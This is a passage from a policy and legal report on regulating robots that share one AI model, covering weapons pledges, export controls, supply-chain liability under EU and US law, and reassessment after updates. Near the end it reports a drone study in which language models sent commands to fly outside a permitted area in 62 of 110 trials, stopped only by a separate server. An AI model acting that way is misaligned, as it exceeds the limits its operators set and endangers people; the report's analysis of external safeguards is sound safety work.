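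Agility's work for the Air Force doesn't break the pledge, since inspecting aircraft doesn't involve arming a robot. Model R's supply robot would also comply, even when carrying shells, and so would an unarmed border patrol robot. The signatories were worried about guns on robots that the public meets, and they explicitly didn't object to the technology that states already use for defence.

Nobody checks whether companies keep a pledge or penalizes them for breaking it, and companies can decline to join. NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* describes Foundation as breaking ranks with the companies that signed. Companies can also change their minds, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped its own public commitment not to build AI for weapons. Its subsidiary Google DeepMind now makes one of the leading robot models. A company short of money may find such promises especially hard to keep.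 *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Foundation missed payroll in October 2026. If a struggling robotics company sells its model's weights, the buyer may not share the founders' views.

Licence terms are stronger because a court can enforce them. Model R's developer could forbid weapons, require each robot maker to put the same term in its own sales contracts, and cancel the licence of a maker that doesn't. But the terms bind only those who agree to them, and a developer may never find out how robots are used inside an army base. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as Physical Intelligence did with π0, it can't take them back.

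States are also unusual customers. Under a US statute, a copyright owner whose work the federal government uses without permission can sue for compensation but can't get an injunction. If copyright protects Model R's weights, which is unsettled, the developer might win money from the Air Force but couldn't make it stop using them.

### Export controls

Export controls are a hybrid scheme, much older than any AI law, that combines a technical list with checks on the buyer and the use. An exporter needs a licence for listed goods and software, and authorities can also require one for unlisted goods if the end use concerns them.

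The technical list that the EU shares with the United States and other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, covers only a few unusual robots. These include robots designed for high radiation, for altitudes above 30,000 metres, or to meet safety standards for places where munitions could explode. The list does not cover ordinary humanoids. It might cover the supply robot if its maker designed it to handle ammunition safely, so extra safety work could subject the robot to export controls that would not apply to a less careful design.

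Lists based on compute would not cover Model R either. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California and New York use. In May 2025, the government announced that it would rescind the rule.

The end-use checks are more promising but also have gaps. EU law can require a licence for an unlisted product meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. But it defines military use narrowly, mainly as building the product into weapons and other listed military goods, or using it to develop, make or maintain them, so a robot that stacks food in a barracks may not count. US rules also depend on the buyer. They restrict some sales to military users in countries such as China and Russia, although for China the restriction covers only certain listed items.

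Export controls don't affect a developer that sells to its own country's army, because nothing crosses a border. Controls written for physical shipments are also hard to apply to a model that runs on a server in the developer's country while controlling a robot abroad.

Still, the method suits a shared model better than a pledge does. The exporter has to ask who will use the product and for what, and often needs a signed statement from the buyer. Lawmakers could ask the same of Model R's developer for domestic sales to armies and border forces. This would have the same weakness as export checks, since officials can rarely check a robot again after delivery.

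### Rules by country of origin

In July 2026 the United States banned new foreign-made humanoids. Such a ban is much easier to enforce than an end-use check, because customs officers can see where a machine comes from but not what somebody will do with it in three years. The usual reasons for such rules are also serious. A robot with cameras and a network connection could send recordings abroad, and a hostile government might be able to disable a whole fleet or give it orders through an update.

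But a robot's origin is almost no guide to its use. The ban applies equally to a foreign laundry robot and a foreign robot soldier, and it does nothing to stop an American company from arming a humanoid. The two approaches can also treat the same firm very differently. Unitree, for example, signed the 2022 pledge, but the Pentagon added it to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, as The Next Web reports.

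A shared model also makes origin harder to define. Suppose an American factory assembles a humanoid from American parts and loads weights that a foreign developer trained. A rule based only on where the body was built would classify the robot as domestic, even though a foreign model controls every movement. An American model can also run in a foreign body. An origin rule would have to cover the weights and updates to protect against sabotage through software, but neither passes through customs. It would also need to cover humanoids already in the country, since a ban on new ones leaves them running.

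### Whether a developer can hold a state to its limits

The clearest test so far involves a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can force defence contractors to keep a product out of their Pentagon work.

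The government's case is stronger than it may seem. In a democracy, voters can remove the officials who decide how an army fights, but not a supplier's executives. The law already limits what soldiers may do. A supplier that can change or withdraw a model also has influence over the operations that depend on it, and no army would want that during a battle.

Anthropic argues that today's models aren't reliable enough to run weapons without a human, and that a company may decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers dangerous. It also argues that the government used a security power to punish it for saying so. An army that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else without declaring the supplier a risk to the country.

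The courts have split on whether the designations are lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

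A developer can refuse to sell to the army, but it may lose more revenue if it tries to sell with conditions. Suppose the army provides 5% of Model R's revenue, and civilian firms that also have defence contracts provide another 20%. If the developer refuses to sell to the army, it loses 5%. If its conditions lead to a designation, up to 25% could be at risk, because some of those firms might find it simpler to drop the model everywhere than to keep it out of their defence work.

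The appeals ruling poses a particular problem for robot developers. If Model R runs in its developer's cloud, the developer can enforce a ban on weapons by cutting off the service, but the majority treated that kind of influence as a risk. If the developer hands over the weights, the army has less to fear from the developer, but nobody outside the base can check whether it obeys the ban. The ruling doesn't prevent a developer from asking for limits, and a different government might accept them, but limits that depend on the customer's goodwill are weakest with the customers most likely to want weapons.

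A legislature could instead write the limits into procurement law. The limits would then apply to the army whichever model it bought, and no single company would have to risk a quarter of its revenue to defend them.

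## Deciding who in the supply chain owes which duty

A risk tier sets the duties for a robot but does not determine who must carry them out. With a shared model, the developer, the robot maker, the integrator and the deployer could each carry out some of the duties, and each has some reason to leave them to the others. The law also has to decide who pays if the robot causes harm anyway.

Suppose a family in Germany buys a home humanoid that runs on Model R in February 2027. The label has a 3-kilogram load limit and a warning to keep children out of the room. A month later, a parent asks the robot to bring a 5-kilogram pot of soup to the table while a four-year-old is playing on the kitchen floor. The robot's grip slips and the soup burns the child, whose losses come to €150,000. Investigators find that Model R often fails to follow load limits. They also find that the robot maker fitted force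 sensors in the wrists but never connected them to anything that could stop a lift.

### Four tests for placing a duty

The first question is who can control the hazard. The developer can change the weights in every robot that uses them, the maker can connect the sensors, and the parent can take the child out of the kitchen. Since all three have some control, the question is less useful for choosing among them than for ruling out others, such as the shop that sold the robot in a sealed box.

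The parties hold different information. The developer knows what the training data covered and how often the model broke load limits in tests. The robot's maker knows how firmly its hand can grip, and only the family knows that a small child lives in the house. Whoever has a piece of information can act on it or tell somebody who can.

The third test is who can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), called this party the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose 50,000 humanoids would cause 20 such burns a year if nobody took steps to prevent them. The figures below are invented, and the last row values a family's time at €10 an hour.

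| Precaution | Who takes it | First-year cost | Burns prevented | Cost per burn prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model to obey load limits | Developer | €0.5 million | 12 | €42,000 |
| Connect the wrist sensors, at €20 a robot | Robot maker | €1 million | 18 | €56,000 |
| Watch the robot for 10 minutes a day | Families | €30 million | 19 | €1.6 million |

The maker still owes a duty even though the developer can prevent burns at a lower cost. Eight burns a year remain after retraining, and the sensors would prevent about seven of them. At €150,000 a burn, the sensors would save €1.08 million in the first year at a cost of €1 million, and they would keep preventing burns after that. A rule that made only the lowest-cost party responsible would not require the maker to add them.

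The last test is who can pay. This is a poor reason to give somebody a duty to prevent accidents, because a rich shop chain can't retrain a model. But ability to pay still matters, because a firm that could never afford the damage it might cause has less reason to prevent it, and its victims may get nothing. That is a real concern in a young industry, where the humanoid maker Foundation missed payroll in October 2026. Twenty burns a year would cost €3 million, or €60 per robot, which a maker can add to the price. A single family usually can't absorb the €150,000 cost of one burn.

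### The case for each actor

The main argument against making the developer responsible is that it can't foresee every use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts this with single-purpose systems, whose developers often work closely with the customer. It links the problem of unforeseen uses to a general reluctance to hold creators of general-purpose systems liable for harm further down the supply chain if those systems have substantial lawful uses.

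The argument for placing duties on the developer starts with control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system built on another firm's model as a stack of layers in which different firms hold rights. On this view, recording a downstream firm as the system's owner does not make it responsible for layers it can't control. A robot maker that calls Model R through the developer's cloud can't inspect or correct the weights.

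The robot maker has the strongest case for bearing the main responsibility, because it chooses the model and is often the only firm that sees it working in the finished robot. An injured person can also find the maker's name on the robot. The argument for putting the main responsibility on the deployer, which is close to Google's 2023 position on the AI Act, is that the deployer knows the site. That argument fits a factory with a safety engineer much better than a family.

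Lawmakers could resolve much of this disagreement by assigning duties according to hazard. Model R's developer can't foresee that a particular house has steep stairs, but it can foresee that any robot with arms will eventually encounter a load that is too heavy. The developer should therefore test for load limits, the robot's maker should make it safe in the homes it is sold for, and the family should have only simple duties.

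### When a later firm becomes the provider

EU law divides the duties differently. Under the AI Act, most high-risk duties fall on the provider, and Article 25 determines when a later firm takes over that role. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways for this to happen:

- **Rebranding.** A shop chain sells the walking toy, which is probably high-risk, under its own name.
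- **Substantial modification.** A hospital makes a major change to its surgical robot, and the robot remains high-risk.
- **A new purpose.** A factory buys a control system meant for packing boxes and uses it to rank workers, which makes it high-risk.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the third route also applies to general-purpose systems. Under all three routes, the first provider stops being the provider of that particular system. The legal text allows a contract to allocate the duties differently only in the case of rebranding.

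A separate rule covers toys, medical devices and the other products in Section A of the Act's Annex I. If the AI is a high-risk safety component and comes with the product under the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is the provider. The companies that make the walking toy and the surgical robot therefore have the provider's duties, although neither trained the model.

### What the first provider must hand over

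Since July 2026, Article 25(2) has specified what the first provider owes its successor: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The European Union also made breaches punishable by the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

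This duty is limited by trade secret protection, which a reluctant developer could invoke to resist it. It also applies only to the provider of an AI *system*. A developer that sells a complete cloud control system is covered, but one that delivers only model weights probably isn't, because the Act treats a model as one component of a system.

The first provider can also opt out by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the box-packing system came with such a statement, the factory that used it to rank workers would still become the provider, but it could not demand any documents. The opt-out is fair to a developer that decided not to serve a market and whose customer ignored its terms. But adding the statement takes almost no effort, so many developers will add it, and the firms that repurpose a system will often have the least information about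 it.

The opt-out's usefulness will depend on how courts interpret the word "clearly". A court could sensibly follow the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification and ignore small print that contradicts the provider's marketing.

### Written agreements with model suppliers

Article 25(4) matters more for Model R because it names suppliers of AI models as well as systems. While lawmakers were negotiating the 2026 changes, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The final text covers suppliers of any AI model used in a high-risk system.

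The supplier and the high-risk provider must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. For the walking toy, the agreement would presumably cover the data the developer used, the model's behavior near small children, and access for the toy maker's own tests. The opt-out appears only in Article 25(2), so a developer that knowingly supplies the toy maker can't use it to avoid the written agreement.

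*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that suppliers should also state whether, and under what conditions, their model suits the intended high-risk use. The EU's AI Office is allowed to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements but, according to the paper, had not done so. In the meantime, the Society for Computers & Law, a professional body, offers sample clauses.

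### Openly released weights

A written agreement is hard to arrange when anybody can download the model. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless these are general-purpose AI models. If Model R is general-purpose and its developer publishes the weights, the developer still needs a written agreement with a toy maker that uses them, even though it may not know the toy maker exists. Standard terms on the download page might be enough, though no court has confirmed this.

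The Act's separate, looser rules for general-purpose models normally require the developer to give documentation to firms that build on the model. They waive this duty for open-source models without systemic risk if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. If Model R isn't general-purpose, an open release frees its developer from both duties, and the toy maker has to work with whatever the developer chose to publish.

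### The gap for machinery

Nothing in Article 25 helps the makers of Model R's original three robots. The army's supply robot is outside the Act. Article 25(4) covers only suppliers to high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to the home humanoid, which isn't high-risk, or to a factory arm whose AI isn't high-risk.

If the factory robot's AI is high-risk because it is a safety component, the result is the same for a different reason. Since machinery moved to Section B of Annex I, only a short list of the Act's provisions applies directly to such AI. Article 25 isn't on that list, or among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide, describes the protection for machinery as relocated, not dropped, which is right about the maker's duties but wrong about the supplier's.

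The Act's duties on general-purpose models narrow the gap but don't close it. These duties attach to the model, so moving machinery to another section doesn't affect them. If Model R is general-purpose, its developer must give robot makers documentation that lets them understand what the model can and can't do. The Act's list for this documentation includes the model's architecture, its inputs and outputs, and where its training data came from, but not results from tests of load limits or of whether the model detects a person's hand.

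The Commission must keep the level of protection in the new machinery requirements consistent with the AI Act, but it probably couldn't use them to order a model's developer to document the model. It can only add health and safety requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and those bind the firms that make machines and related products. It could, however, tell a robot maker not to use an undocumented model.

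The table shows what the AI Act requires the developer of Model R to give the firm that uses the model, assuming the developer sells it commercially and keeps the weights private.

| Where the firm uses Model R | If Model R is general-purpose | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot, high-risk or not | Model documentation | Nothing |
| Home humanoid | Model documentation | Nothing |
| Feature that ranks workers | Model documentation and a written agreement | A written agreement |
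| Walking toy or surgical robot | Model documentation and a written agreement | A written agreement |

If Model R outputs only movements and a court accepts that it isn't general-purpose, its developer owes the makers of factory and home robots nothing under the AI Act. From August 2028, the maker of a high-risk machine will have to meet requirements on training data and technical documentation for a model it didn't train, without a legal right to the developer's records. Lawmakers could fix this by adding Article 25(4) to the provisions that apply directly to Section B products, but that would take a new law.

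### What machinery law asks of software suppliers

Machinery law puts duties on some software companies. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, software can itself be a safety component if its supplier sells it separately and intends it to perform a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and the machine can work without it or with an ordinary component in its place.

A company that sells a program to detect people and stop the arm meets these conditions, so it has all of a manufacturer's duties, including designing the program to the safety requirements, completing the right assessment, keeping the technical file for at least ten years and warning authorities about dangers. Model R's developer doesn't have these duties, because the arm can't work without Model R and the developer sells it to move the arm, not to protect people.

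The remaining duties fall on the firms that build the machine. A robot arm that can't yet do a specific job is often "partly completed machinery". Its maker must supply assembly instructions and a declaration, and the integrator that turns it into a working cell becomes the manufacturer of that cell. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is also a manufacturer. A machine that lacks only the software for its planned application still counts as machinery, so a robot maker can't avoid these duties by leaving the software out.

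Authorities can ask a manufacturer for source code when they need it to check safety. But the Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language that humans can understand, so the term doesn't cover a file of 4 billion numbers. An inspector might receive the program that runs Model R and still learn little about why the arm moved.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a newer law, probably does apply to the developer directly. It covers software sold in the EU, and since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a first warning and 72 hours for a full notification. The developer would have to report it if an attacker tricked the humanoids into ignoring their load limit, but not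 if the model ignored the limit unprompted.

### Filling the gap by contract

A robot maker can use its contract to ask for what the law doesn't give it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists clauses that AI buyers should put in their contracts, including ones on known limitations, data origin, test results, audit rights, notice of model changes, incident reporting and help at the end of the contract. The humanoid's maker would also want the documents in the grid's baseline. If the model runs in the developer's cloud, the maker needs the developer to commit to what happens to 50,000 robots when the service stops.

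The maker may not get these terms. A large customer can reject a developer that refuses them, but a start-up choosing between two or three good models may have to accept the developer's standard terms. A maker that downloads free weights doesn't negotiate terms with the developer.

A contract also can't change a firm's role under the AI Act where the facts and the law assign a different one, as *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* warns. It can't reduce what an injured person may claim either, but it can affect how the firms split the compensation afterwards. Suppose the contract caps the developer's contribution at €50,000 per injury, and national law allows the cap. If the maker pays the burned child €150,000, it can recover at most €50,000 from the developer. With 20 such burns a year, the maker would bear at least €2 million, even if the weights caused every burn.

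### Liability for defective software in the EU

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) comes much closer to the four tests. It makes software a product, whether the software runs on the robot or in the cloud, and makes the manufacturer liable without fault. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

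The maker of the robot and the maker of a defective component can both be liable for the same injury, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. Model weights probably count as a component, because the directive lists AI systems as software and defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that a manufacturer integrates. A developer might argue that weights are mere information, which the directive doesn't count as a product, but these provisions make that argument weak. If Model R runs in the cloud, it is also a service the robot needs to do its job, and the directive treats such services as components.

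The directive treats openly released weights differently than the AI Act does. It exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model would normally be exempt, but a robot maker that built the model into a product would be liable for its defects. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid cloud service might not be exempt, because the directive also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business.

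The directive protects people, not businesses. A worker injured by the factory arm can claim, but the factory can't claim for a dented car body. The directive also doesn't make a deployer liable merely for running a robot. A claim against the deployer depends on national law and usually requires proof of fault. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025, as the law firm CMS notes in an article also titled *Physical AI*.

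Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are split over bringing AI liability rules back. One Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works well for Model R's developer and maker, whom the new product rules already cover, but less well for a deployer, because nobody expects the owner of a phone charger to have tested it.

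According to the European Parliament, the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for national laws. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new law covers apps, software and AI systems from that date. Austria is late, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. People can't normally enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it, so an Austrian family with the same humanoid might have to rely on older rules for a while.

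### The burned child's claim

The family's robot came onto the market in 2027, so the new rules apply. The child's lawyers would probably sue the maker first. The maker can't rely on the warning label, because under the directive, warnings don't make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of attention and the behaviour of children. The robot looks defective, because it works in a kitchen and tries to lift whatever it is told to, though the force sensors in its wrists aren't connected.

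The lawyers need evidence to prove the defect. Once they have shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant records, and it must presume a defect if the maker refuses. But the maker can disclose only the records it has, so if the developer never handed over its load-limit tests, the lawyers may have to sue the developer to see them. The case is slower and more expensive because the developer had no duty to share that information before the accident.

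The humanoid's low tier also makes the claim harder to prove. A court presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, including a rule that requires the product to keep logs. The AI Act's logging duty applies only to high-risk systems, which the humanoid isn't, so the lawyers can't use a missing log to get this presumption. But the court must still presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the child to prove one and the child shows that a defect is likely.

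The developer has two main defences. It can argue that the fault lay in the robot's design or in the maker's instructions, and the unconnected sensors support this. But a missing safeguard doesn't explain why the model ignored the limit. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult, because Jindal and colleagues had already published tests in which leading models broke stated load limits in more than a third of cases.

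A court could well hold both firms liable. The child would collect €150,000 once, from either or both, and the firms would then divide the cost under national law. If the maker had gone bankrupt, the developer would owe the full amount, so joint liability also satisfies the ability-to-pay test. The maker can, however, agree in advance not to recover anything from a developer that is a small enterprise, with fewer than 50 staff and a modest turnover.

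The parent ignored the label, but this probably doesn't reduce the child's compensation. The directive allows a reduction when the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was at fault, and a four-year-old isn't responsible for a parent. If the soup had burned the parent instead, a court could reduce the award.

### The same accident in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts address similar questions in a different order. Sellers are generally liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but for a faulty design many states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative existed. That is easy to show if the robot's wrists already had sensors that could have been connected. It is much harder for a model with 4 billion parameters, so the robot's maker is a more natural target for a claim than the model's developer.

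It is also less certain that the developer sold a product. US courts have traditionally limited the term to physical goods, and they disagree about software sold by itself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. The humanoid is plainly a product, and a supplier can be liable for a component that is itself defective, but Model R's developer could contest whether weights on a server count as a product. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes California's lawsuit against OpenAI as another test of how existing law handles harm caused by models and agents.

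In the United States, the family's lawyers can demand documents from the developer without suing it, which partly makes up for the lack of a duty to share them earlier. In many states, the shop that sold the robot may also be strictly liable, whereas under the EU directive a shop in the EU is normally liable only if it fails to name its supplier or another responsible firm. But in states that divide damages by fault, the family may collect less from the maker if the jury blames the parent for part of the accident.

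### Duties by actor

EU law matches the four tests fairly well once somebody is hurt, but less well before the accident. At that stage the developer has few duties, even though it knows the most about the weights and can often act most cheaply. The table compares the law with the tests for Model R's civilian robots.

| Actor | Duty that the tests support | What EU law requires | Law and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
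| Developer | Test the weights for hazards common to most settings | No such duty for a model of Model R's size | Disagree |
| Developer | Tell robot makers about limits and known failures | Depends on the robot and on whether the model is general-purpose | Partly agree |
| Developer | Collect accident reports by model version and warn every maker | No such duty for these robots | Disagree |
| Developer | Pay for injuries that flawed weights cause | Liable without fault alongside the maker, unless it released the weights non-commercially | Mostly agree |
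| Robot maker | Limit speed and force, and stop unsafe movements | Required by product safety law | Agree |
| Robot maker | Document how it uses the model, with the developer supplying the training records | For high-risk machinery from August 2028, must document a model it didn't train, with no right to the records | Disagree |
| Robot maker | Pay for injuries that the finished robot causes | Liable without fault, including for components it integrates | Agree |
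| Integrator | Check the finished cell, including fences and stops | Usually has the manufacturer's duties for the whole cell | Agree |
| Factory as deployer | Train staff, keep the robot within its operating domain and report problems | General workplace safety law applies, but the AI Act's deployer duties don't carry over to machinery | Partly agree |
| Household as deployer | Follow a short label and install safety updates | No duty under product law, but its own compensation may fall if it doesn't | Agree |

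## Reassessing when the model or its use changes

A robot's risk tier can become wrong within a month of sale if the owner gives the robot a new job, the developer replaces the shared weights, or an integrator fine-tunes them. These changes have quite different legal consequences, and each makes a different part of the safety evidence out of date.

### New uses after the sale

Suppose a supervisor decides to have the fenced factory arm hand brackets directly to workers. Because Model R follows instructions, the supervisor only has to type the new task and bypass the switch that stops the arm when the gate opens. Trained adults can now come within reach, which moves the arm from level 2 to level 3 in the grid.

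The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines "substantial modification" narrowly. The term covers only a physical or digital change to a machine after its sale that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either guards or protective devices that involve altering the machine's safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

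The typed task doesn't change the machine, so it probably isn't a modification. Bypassing the switch is a substantial modification because the arm now needs a scanner connected to its safety controller. Whoever makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's obligations, according to Taylor Wessing's *new rules for machinery products* (2023).

Suppose a family asks its housework humanoid to lift a grandmother out of bed. The hardware and software haven't changed, and the AI Act's duties for deployers don't cover private use. Even under machinery law, non-professional users who substantially modify a machine don't become manufacturers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Sparing families these legal duties makes sense, but it means nobody has to reassess the robot.

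The robot's force sensors could detect the unusual load, or the maker could see the new task in its usage records. If neither happens, the first sign may be an accident. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that the most common problem among recalled devices was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected. This affected 12 devices, while 11 had faults in how the software ran, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

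A new use doesn't change the model's weights, so the results of the developer's hazard tests still apply. But the factory has to test whether the arm stops in time near workers. The humanoid's maker would have to test how the robot grips a human body and what happens if it falls while carrying someone.

### Updates to the shared weights

A robot maker that stores the model's weights on its robots will notice an update because a new file arrives. If the model runs in the developer's cloud, the maker may not notice an update until the robots behave differently, unless the service sends a version number with each chunk of actions.

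Under machinery law, an update that the robot maker planned isn't a substantial modification, even if it makes the robot more dangerous. The definition doesn't state how specific the plan must be. A line in the manual such as "software may change" shouldn't be enough, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

The definition also doesn't cover flaws that a guard can't fix. If an update makes Model R worse at staying within load limits, the remedy is to retrain the model. Taken literally, the definition doesn't count such an update as a substantial modification, even if nobody planned it.

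Other duties fill part of the gap. Manufacturers must keep a production series compliant when the design changes. They must also correct, withdraw or recall machines, but only once they have reason to believe the machines don't comply. The home humanoid probably falls under radio equipment law, and for it the European Commission's non-binding general guide to product rules treats software updates as maintenance unless they may affect compliance.

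New weights can change any behaviour, so the developer should repeat all the hazard tests. The most useful comparison runs the old and new versions on the same scenes and asks whether the new one is worse by more than a set margin. If both versions fail at a rate p, and δ is the largest acceptable increase, each version needs roughly

n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(1.64 + 0.84)² / δ²

trials. The two constants give a 5% chance of passing an update that is worse by δ and an 80% chance of passing one that is no worse. For a failure rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, n is about 4,900. At one trial a minute, testing both versions would keep one robot busy for almost a week. Simulation is much faster, and matching the scenes usually reduces the number of trials.

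### Fine-tuning by an integrator

An integrator knows when it has fine-tuned a model, but the developer knows only if the fine-tuning happens in the developer's own cloud. Comparing digital fingerprints of the original and fine-tuned files shows that the weights differ, but not whether the new weights are more dangerous.

The AI Act's one-third compute test will almost never detect this change. Machinery law suits fine-tuning better because its test is based on risk. If several firms modify a complex machine, each is responsible for its own part, though the Law Society of Ireland warns that separating the parts can be difficult. Separating changes to a model's weights is even harder, because fine-tuning on 200 recordings of one task can alter how the robot does another.

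Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), propose a legal test that combines compute with a structured search for new or increased risks. Under the second part, training that turns a towel-folding robot into a surgical one would count, even if it used very little compute.

Hacker and Holweg also suggest that the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and that the firm customising it test the result in its intended setting. Keeping a copy of the base model helps engineers trace faults. After an accident, they could feed the same camera images to both versions. They would need many replays because Model R starts each chunk from random noise. If the base model broke the load limit in 3 of 300 replays and the tuned version broke it in 90 of 300, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause. However, Hacker and Holweg mainly discuss language models, and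 once two versions of a robot model move differently, the recorded images no longer match what the robot's cameras would have recorded.

The integrator has to repeat the site tests and choose which hazard tests to run again. Fine-tuning can weaken behaviours unrelated to the new data, so running a short sample of every hazard test is safer than running one or two in full.

### When an update ends the grace period

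The cut-off for the walking toy's exemption under the AI Act's grace period is 2 August 2028. A significant design change after that date ends the exemption, including for toys already in use. Earlier changes don't affect it, which gives toy makers a reason to finish major redesigns by 1 August.

The Act's preamble treats a "significant" change as equivalent in substance to the Act's concept of a substantial modification. That concept is broader than the one in machinery law and covers changes that the provider didn't plan in its first assessment and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. An older toy has never been assessed under the AI Act, so there may be no list of planned changes to compare with an update. A careful maker would write that list before the deadline.

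Retraining the toy to walk on thick carpet probably isn't a significant change, but turning it into a tutor that marks a child's homework probably is, because its purpose changes. A maker that fixes a safety flaw with a large update could lose the exemption, so it has a reason to delay the fix or choose a smaller one. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting updates that demonstrably reduce risk and add no functions.

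Factory robots may not benefit from the grace period in the same way. The European Union kept it for high-risk AI in machinery, but it delays only the AI Act's duties. The AI requirements for machines will come through the Machinery Regulation, so older designs will need a transition rule in that regulation too.

### A factory update that reaches the homes

Suppose factories ask for more parts per hour, and the developer trains a version of Model R that moves robot arms 40% faster. The developer tests the new version on fenced robots and releases it under the label "latest". The home humanoids are also set to use "latest", so 50,000 of them switch to the new version overnight.

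Energy rises with the square of speed, so the humanoid's arm now hits with 1.96 times as much energy. The humanoid was already at level 4, the highest, so its tier stays the same. But the maker's impact tests used the old speed and no longer describe the robot. The same speed increase could change a lighter home robot's tier. If its most energetic movement carried 50 joules before the update, that movement would now carry 98, which is over the grid's 80-joule boundary and moves the robot from level 3 to level 4.

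In the earlier example, the robots made one dangerous error per million hours. Suppose the update halves that rate in factories, where the arm spends less time over each part, but multiplies it by five in homes, where people walk into the arm's path.

| Setting | Dangerous errors a day before | Dangerous errors a day after |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Homes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.11 | 0.505 |

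A developer with only factory data would call the update a success. EU law wouldn't require an outsider to check the update first, because the humanoid isn't high-risk and its maker agreed to receive updates.

As a precaution, the maker can release the update to a few homes first. If 500 robots receive it, ten days of use would cause 0.05 dangerous errors on average, compared with 5 across the whole fleet. But the trial would almost certainly record no dangerous errors, since those 500 robots would average one every 200 days. The maker therefore has to count something more common, such as the times a robot brakes hard because a person is too close. If these near misses are a thousand times as frequent as dangerous errors, the trial homes would record about 50 in ten days instead of the usual 10, and the maker could stop the release.

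A digital signature alone wouldn't have helped, because it proves only who issued the update and that nobody has altered it. A factory update from the real developer passes both checks in a home. The signature should also cover a list of approved robot types, and the robot should require a second signature from its maker, added after the maker has run its own tests. If the model runs in the cloud, the robot has no file to check, so the maker needs a contract that lets it stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

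### Limits on place, speed and task

A speed limit in the humanoid's motor controller would have prevented the faster movements, whatever commands the new weights produced. Limits on speed and force are the easiest to enforce because the controller can measure both without interpreting the scene. A limit on tasks is much weaker because software has to recognise that "help Grandma up" means lifting a person.

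The best evidence on limiting where a robot may operate comes from drones. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), researchers ordered language models to fly drones outside a permitted area. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62 they sent the command, and a separate server refused it every time. With only 62 trials, the server's true failure rate could still be almost 5%, but it was clearly a better safeguard than the models' own judgement.

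A separate limit can have its own bugs. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes several in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. The software checked a planned flight against the map of restricted areas before take-off but didn't check it again if the map changed. A drone could also get stuck between two restricted zones, because the manoeuvre for leaving one pushed it towards the other. A home robot with the first bug could enter a nursery that a parent had marked as off limits after the robot planned to tidy it.

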